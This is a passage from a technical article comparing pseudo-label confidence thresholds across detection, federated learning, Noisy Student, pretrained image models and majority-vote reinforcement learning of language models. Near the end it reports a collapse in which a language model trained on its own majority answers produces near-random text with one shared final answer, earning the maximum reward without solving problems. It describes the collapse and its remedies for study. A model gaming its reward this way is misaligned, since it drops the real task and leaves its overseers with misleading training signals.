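| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Raising the threshold removes both false boxes but adds five missed cars. The missed cars can harm training a lot because they are labelled as background. If the detector gives one of them a probability of 0.8 of being a car, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the car logit down with a gradient of 0.8. If the box had passed the threshold, cross-entropy would have pushed the logit up with a gradient of only 0.2.

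*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K (BDD). A teacher detector learns from the labelled images and labels the rest once, and a student then trains on both. The score is mean average precision, which is averaged over the classes and rewards finding objects while penalising false boxes.

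A threshold of 0.4 was best with 15% of KITTI or 10% of BDD labelled, while 0.7 did better with 25% labelled. With more labels, the teacher is confident about more of the real objects, so a high threshold excludes fewer of them. With 10% of BDD labelled, a threshold of 0.9 lowered the score by about three points. Pseudo-labels never raised the score by more than about two points, so a badly chosen threshold can lower it by more than the method improves it.

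With only 1% of BDD labelled, the student did worse than its teacher at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the pseudo-labels missed 64% of the objects, and the student scored 13.46 against the teacher's 14.43. Precision fell from 9.6 to 7.5 for bicycles and from 17.1 to 13.6 for pedestrians, but rose from 35.6 to 36.6 for cars.

Discarding every image with a missed object is too strict. On KITTI with 10% labelled, it left 2,668 of 5,866 training images and lowered the student's score from 48.45 to 47.47. A less strict filter compares the number of boxes with confidence above the threshold to the number above 0.1. If an image has 20 boxes above 0.1 but only four above a threshold of 0.4, the detector has probably missed several objects. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues combined this ratio with a preference for images of rare classes. With 1% of BDD labelled, training on the half of the pseudo-labelled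 images ranked highest by this combination gave a higher score than training on all of them.

They recommend setting τ to the average confidence of correct detections on a labelled validation set, which was about 0.36 on both datasets. This is a quick guide, but it ignores false boxes. Counting missed objects and false boxes at several thresholds uses the same labels and shows the trade-off directly.

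The choice of images to label mattered more than the threshold. On KITTI, labelling images the detector was uncertain about, instead of random ones, raised the student's score by about six points. It also increased the number of labelled examples of the rare class "person sitting" from 51 to 164.

### Distorted images in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In one set of federated experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two medical image datasets, a threshold of 0.9 gave the lowest accuracy on all four. The best thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.5, and lowering the threshold from 0.9 improved accuracy by up to about 17%.

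The likely reason is that this method measures confidence on a heavily distorted image. FixMatch measures it on a weakly augmented one, where the same network is usually more confident. The federated models were also only about 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, so few of their predictions would have reached 0.9 anyway. A threshold copied from another method is only meaningful if both methods calculate confidence in the same way.

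### Low thresholds in large-scale self-training

Noisy Student is a self-training method that reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet in 2020. A teacher model trains on ImageNet, then labels 300 million other images. A student model at least as large as the teacher then trains on both sets, with dropout and strong augmentation, and becomes the next teacher.

Noisy Student uses a confidence threshold of 0.3, which is stricter than it sounds. With 1,000 classes, 0.3 is 300 times the probability of a uniform guess. Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues explain in *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* that the method also takes only the most confident images in each class, up to a quota. If 500,000 images of a class pass 0.3 and the quota is 130,000, the real cut-off for that class is much higher. Only classes with too few images to fill the quota use everything above 0.3, and the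 method repeats some of their images to fill it.

With so much unlabelled data, coverage matters little. Training on a random sixteenth of the 130 million images gave 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for all of them and 83.2% for the model without pseudo-labels. This agrees with Oymak and Gulcu's formula, in which low coverage does less harm as the unlabelled dataset grows. The low threshold probably helps mainly by filling the quotas of rare classes.

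Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested changes to Noisy Student on much smaller datasets. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The last three rows also include longer training and other changes, so they are best compared with one another:

| Version | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7% | 83.7% | 63.9% |
| Hard labels, no threshold | 81.0% | 85.2% | 59.2% |
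| Soft labels, no threshold | 81.2% | 86.9% | 62.2% |
| Class quotas, τ = 0.5 | 83.3% | 86.6% | 68.5% |
| Weighted sampling, no threshold | 81.1% | 88.0% | 69.5% |
| Weighted sampling, entropy threshold | 84.3% | 88.5% | 69.8% |

Accepting every label helped on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher's labels were least accurate, it made the student worse than its teacher, though soft labels made the drop smaller.

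The entropy threshold accepts a prediction if its probabilities, after temperature scaling, are concentrated on a few classes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare it with τ = 0.5 and find gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points, but the two versions also sample images differently. With the same weighted sampling, adding the entropy threshold gained 3.2 points on SVHN, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Choosing the temperature and the cut-off requires a labelled validation set as large as the labelled training set. On the two CIFAR datasets, training on those extra labels might well have helped more than the threshold did.

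### Unlabelled data from unknown classes

Large unlabelled collections often contain images from outside the labelled classes. A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and fox must divide its probability among those three even when the picture shows a horse. Any pseudo-label for such an image is wrong, and a threshold excludes the image only if the classifier's confidence falls below it.

Suppose half of 2,000 unlabelled images come from unknown classes. A threshold accepts 900 of the 1,000 images from the labelled classes, 27 of them with wrong labels, and 200 from the unknown classes, all of them mislabelled. Label error is then 227 out of 1,100, or 21%. The estimate from a held-out set drawn from the labelled classes would be 3%, because that set contains no images from unknown classes. The hand check described earlier would reveal the higher error.

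Soft labels are safer than hard labels for such images. In an experiment with Noisy Student, researchers sorted the unlabelled images into ten bands by the teacher's confidence and trained a student on 1.3 million images from each band. They treated low-confidence images as probably out-of-domain. Both kinds of label helped in the high-confidence bands. In the low-confidence bands, hard labels could reduce accuracy below the 77.3% that a model reached without pseudo-labels, while soft labels did little harm.

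Low confidence is only a rough sign that an image is out-of-domain, because the low bands must also contain difficult images of known classes. The experiment therefore supports soft labels for uncertain predictions in general. With a larger teacher, hard labels worked as well as soft ones or slightly better, so the choice also depends on the teacher.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and an unlabelled mix of 42,000 CIFAR-10 images and 42,000 images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Their improved method reached 92.62% accuracy, only about 1.6 points below the 94.21% it reached when all the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10. Standard Noisy Student lost about 1.4 points, falling from 89.15% to 87.8%.

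They then filtered the images before training, removing any whose representation was too far from every known class's average representation. The representations came from a separate network trained without labels. Filtering raised accuracy to 93.12% for the improved method and 88.14% for standard Noisy Student. These gains are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them. Distance from the known classes is still sensible to measure, because softmax confidence only compares the known classes with one another.

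### Pretrained image models

Many practitioners now start from a large pretrained model instead of a randomly initialised network. With DINOv2, a simple classifier on top of the frozen model reaches 91.7% on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 is a poor test of how useful pseudo-labels are for such models.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, chose six harder datasets, including textures, satellite images, eye scans and a task of judging distances to vehicles. They tested DINOv2 and CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text. LoRA and AdaptFormer are two ways of adapting a pretrained model by training a small number of added weights. The table gives average accuracy over 12 settings, two label counts for each dataset:

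| Training method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| One model's labels, τ = 0 | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Four models' labels, τ = 0 | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse than training on the labelled images alone in every column, but its results varied greatly by dataset. With CLIP, LoRA and two labels per class, it raised accuracy on the satellite images from 72.1% to 77.4%. With DINOv2, LoRA and five labels per class, it lowered accuracy on the distance task from 46.7% to 14.8%, although that task has only four classes.

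Zhang, Mai and colleagues tried giving SoftMatch a better starting point by first adapting DINOv2 to the labelled images. Continued training with SoftMatch then lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures, from 44.9% to 43.9% on eye scans and from 54.0% to 50.1% on the distance task. These falls are not typical, because the datasets were picked for SoftMatch's poor results on them, but they show that weighting pseudo-labels by confidence does not reliably preserve a good model.

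Self-training with τ = 0 uses every pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels stay fixed, and the student starts again from the original pretrained model. When the pseudo-labels came from a single model, this method raised average accuracy in two columns and lowered it in two. On SUN397, a scene dataset with 397 classes, it lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA from 66.8% to 50.5% with six labels per class.

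Labels from four models worked much better, with average gains of 4.8 to 9.9 points over training on the labelled images alone. The four models come from adapting CLIP and DINOv2 with each of the two methods. Each model votes for one class per image, and the vote shares form a soft label. Averaging votes worked better than averaging probabilities, because some models tend to be more confident than others and would dominate an average of probabilities.

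This method has no threshold, but disagreement among the four models reduces the influence of an uncertain label, which is part of what a threshold does. If all four choose cat, the target is 1.0 for cat. If they split evenly between cat and dog, the target is 0.5 for each, so training does not push the student to favour either one.

Thresholds can still matter with pretrained models. In Tarubinga's segmentation experiments with DINOv2, described earlier, a strict threshold scored about five points higher than a loose adaptive one. The four-model experiment doesn't contradict this, because it varies label quality and doesn't compare thresholds on the same labels. With a single pretrained model, the safest approach is to keep a version trained only on labelled data as a baseline and test whether pseudo-labels improve on it.

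Zhang, Mai and colleagues also tuned their settings without labelled validation data. They ranked the candidate settings on seven measures, such as how well the model's features form clusters, and chose those with the best average rank. The chosen settings were on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Three of the measures did nearly as well when used alone, with gaps of at most 2.8 points.

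### Majority votes in language models

A language model can make pseudo-labels for maths problems by answering each one many times. The most common final answer becomes the label, and its share of the answers, called the vote share, serves as the confidence. If 17 is the final answer in 24 of 64 responses and no other answer is as common, the label is 17 and the vote share is 0.375. Reinforcement learning then rewards every response whose final answer is 17.

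Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the test problems themselves, without the true answers and without a minimum vote share. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are maths benchmarks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
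|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Most of these gains are large, even though only 37% of the majority answers on AIME 2024 were right when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were so varied. If the label is wrongly 5, an incorrect response of 8 still gets the correct reward of zero.

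The 92% is not much better than the result of giving every response a reward of zero. That would have been right about 87% of the time, because the model answered about 13% of the problems correctly before training. Also, whenever the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong.

### How a wrong majority grows

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 30% of the time and other answers 30% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote. For a simple model with one logit per answer, the policy gradient for answer *k* is

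$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for answer *k* and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The gradients are +0.24, −0.12 and −0.12, and one step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 49%, 26% and 26%. The next vote is then more likely to pick the same wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems.

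GRPO, the training algorithm in TTRL, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *What If Consensus Lies?* that each winning response then gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$, where *v* is the vote share. Multiplying by *v* gives the total weight of the winning responses, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which is 0.38 for a vote share of 17% and 0.30 for 90%. Without a cut-off, a very weak majority therefore changes the model slightly more than a strong one.

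Sampling more answers prevents only some majority-vote errors. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and its nearest rival 30%, the rival wins almost a third of votes with 16 samples and about 17% with 64. If the probabilities are reversed, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that it is generally impossible to detect that a model's most probable answer is wrong without outside labels.

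Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during TTRL. Across their experiments, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because learning to solve a problem from scratch is a stricter criterion than a fall in accuracy. But for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems even though the average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The stronger Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8%.

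Once a wrong answer had become the majority, the vote rarely returned to the right one. Lin and colleagues suggest tracking how often the majority answer changes between training steps, since these changes became rare before accuracy visibly fell. Their method reduces the reward while the vote is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates once the vote on a contested problem has settled. It raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 57.6% to 59.7% on Qwen3-4B.

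### Vote-share thresholds and collapse

Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and its lead over the next answer is more than 0.125. An answer with 40% of the votes passes if the next answer has 20%, but not if the next answer has 30%. The vote-share threshold is much lower than 0.95, but maths problems have so many possible answers that 40% agreement is informative. When no answer passes, the method can still penalise rare answers that the model generated with high uncertainty.

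With 64 answers per problem, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from TTRL's 41.4% to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a set of science and maths problems on which TTRL broke down, scoring 10.8% compared with 43.1% for this method. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.9 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on Minerva fell from 33.5% to 29.5%. The method also changes the rewards and adds the penalties, so these results do not isolate the effect of the threshold.

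Weighting the votes is an alternative to a cut-off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give more weight to responses whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.6% on Llama-3.2-3B but barely changed it on Qwen2.5-7B (42.0% against 42.3%). *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

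That dependence is dangerous in long training runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers and tested it on separate problems. On two training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because all the responses agree, they earn the maximum reward, and every label would pass any vote-share threshold.

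Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- Fixing the labels. Majority answers from the original model gave similar accuracy and much more stable training, as fixed labels did in Wei and colleagues' image experiments.
- Training on the third of the problems with the highest vote shares. Accuracy kept improving for three passes through this subset and reached about the level of training on true answers for all of DAPO.

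Keeping a third of the problems is equivalent to using a threshold with 33% coverage, and it is the best evidence here that selecting by vote share helps. Part of the benefit may come from training on fewer problems, since training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not collapse either, which Shafayat and colleagues attribute to the small size of that set. Training on a random third of DAPO would help separate the two effects.

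Vote share is therefore most trustworthy when it comes from the original model, before training has rewarded agreement. A sudden jump in average vote share during training is a reason to stop and inspect the answers. The model has collapsed if it gives the same answer to many unrelated problems, which can be checked without labels.
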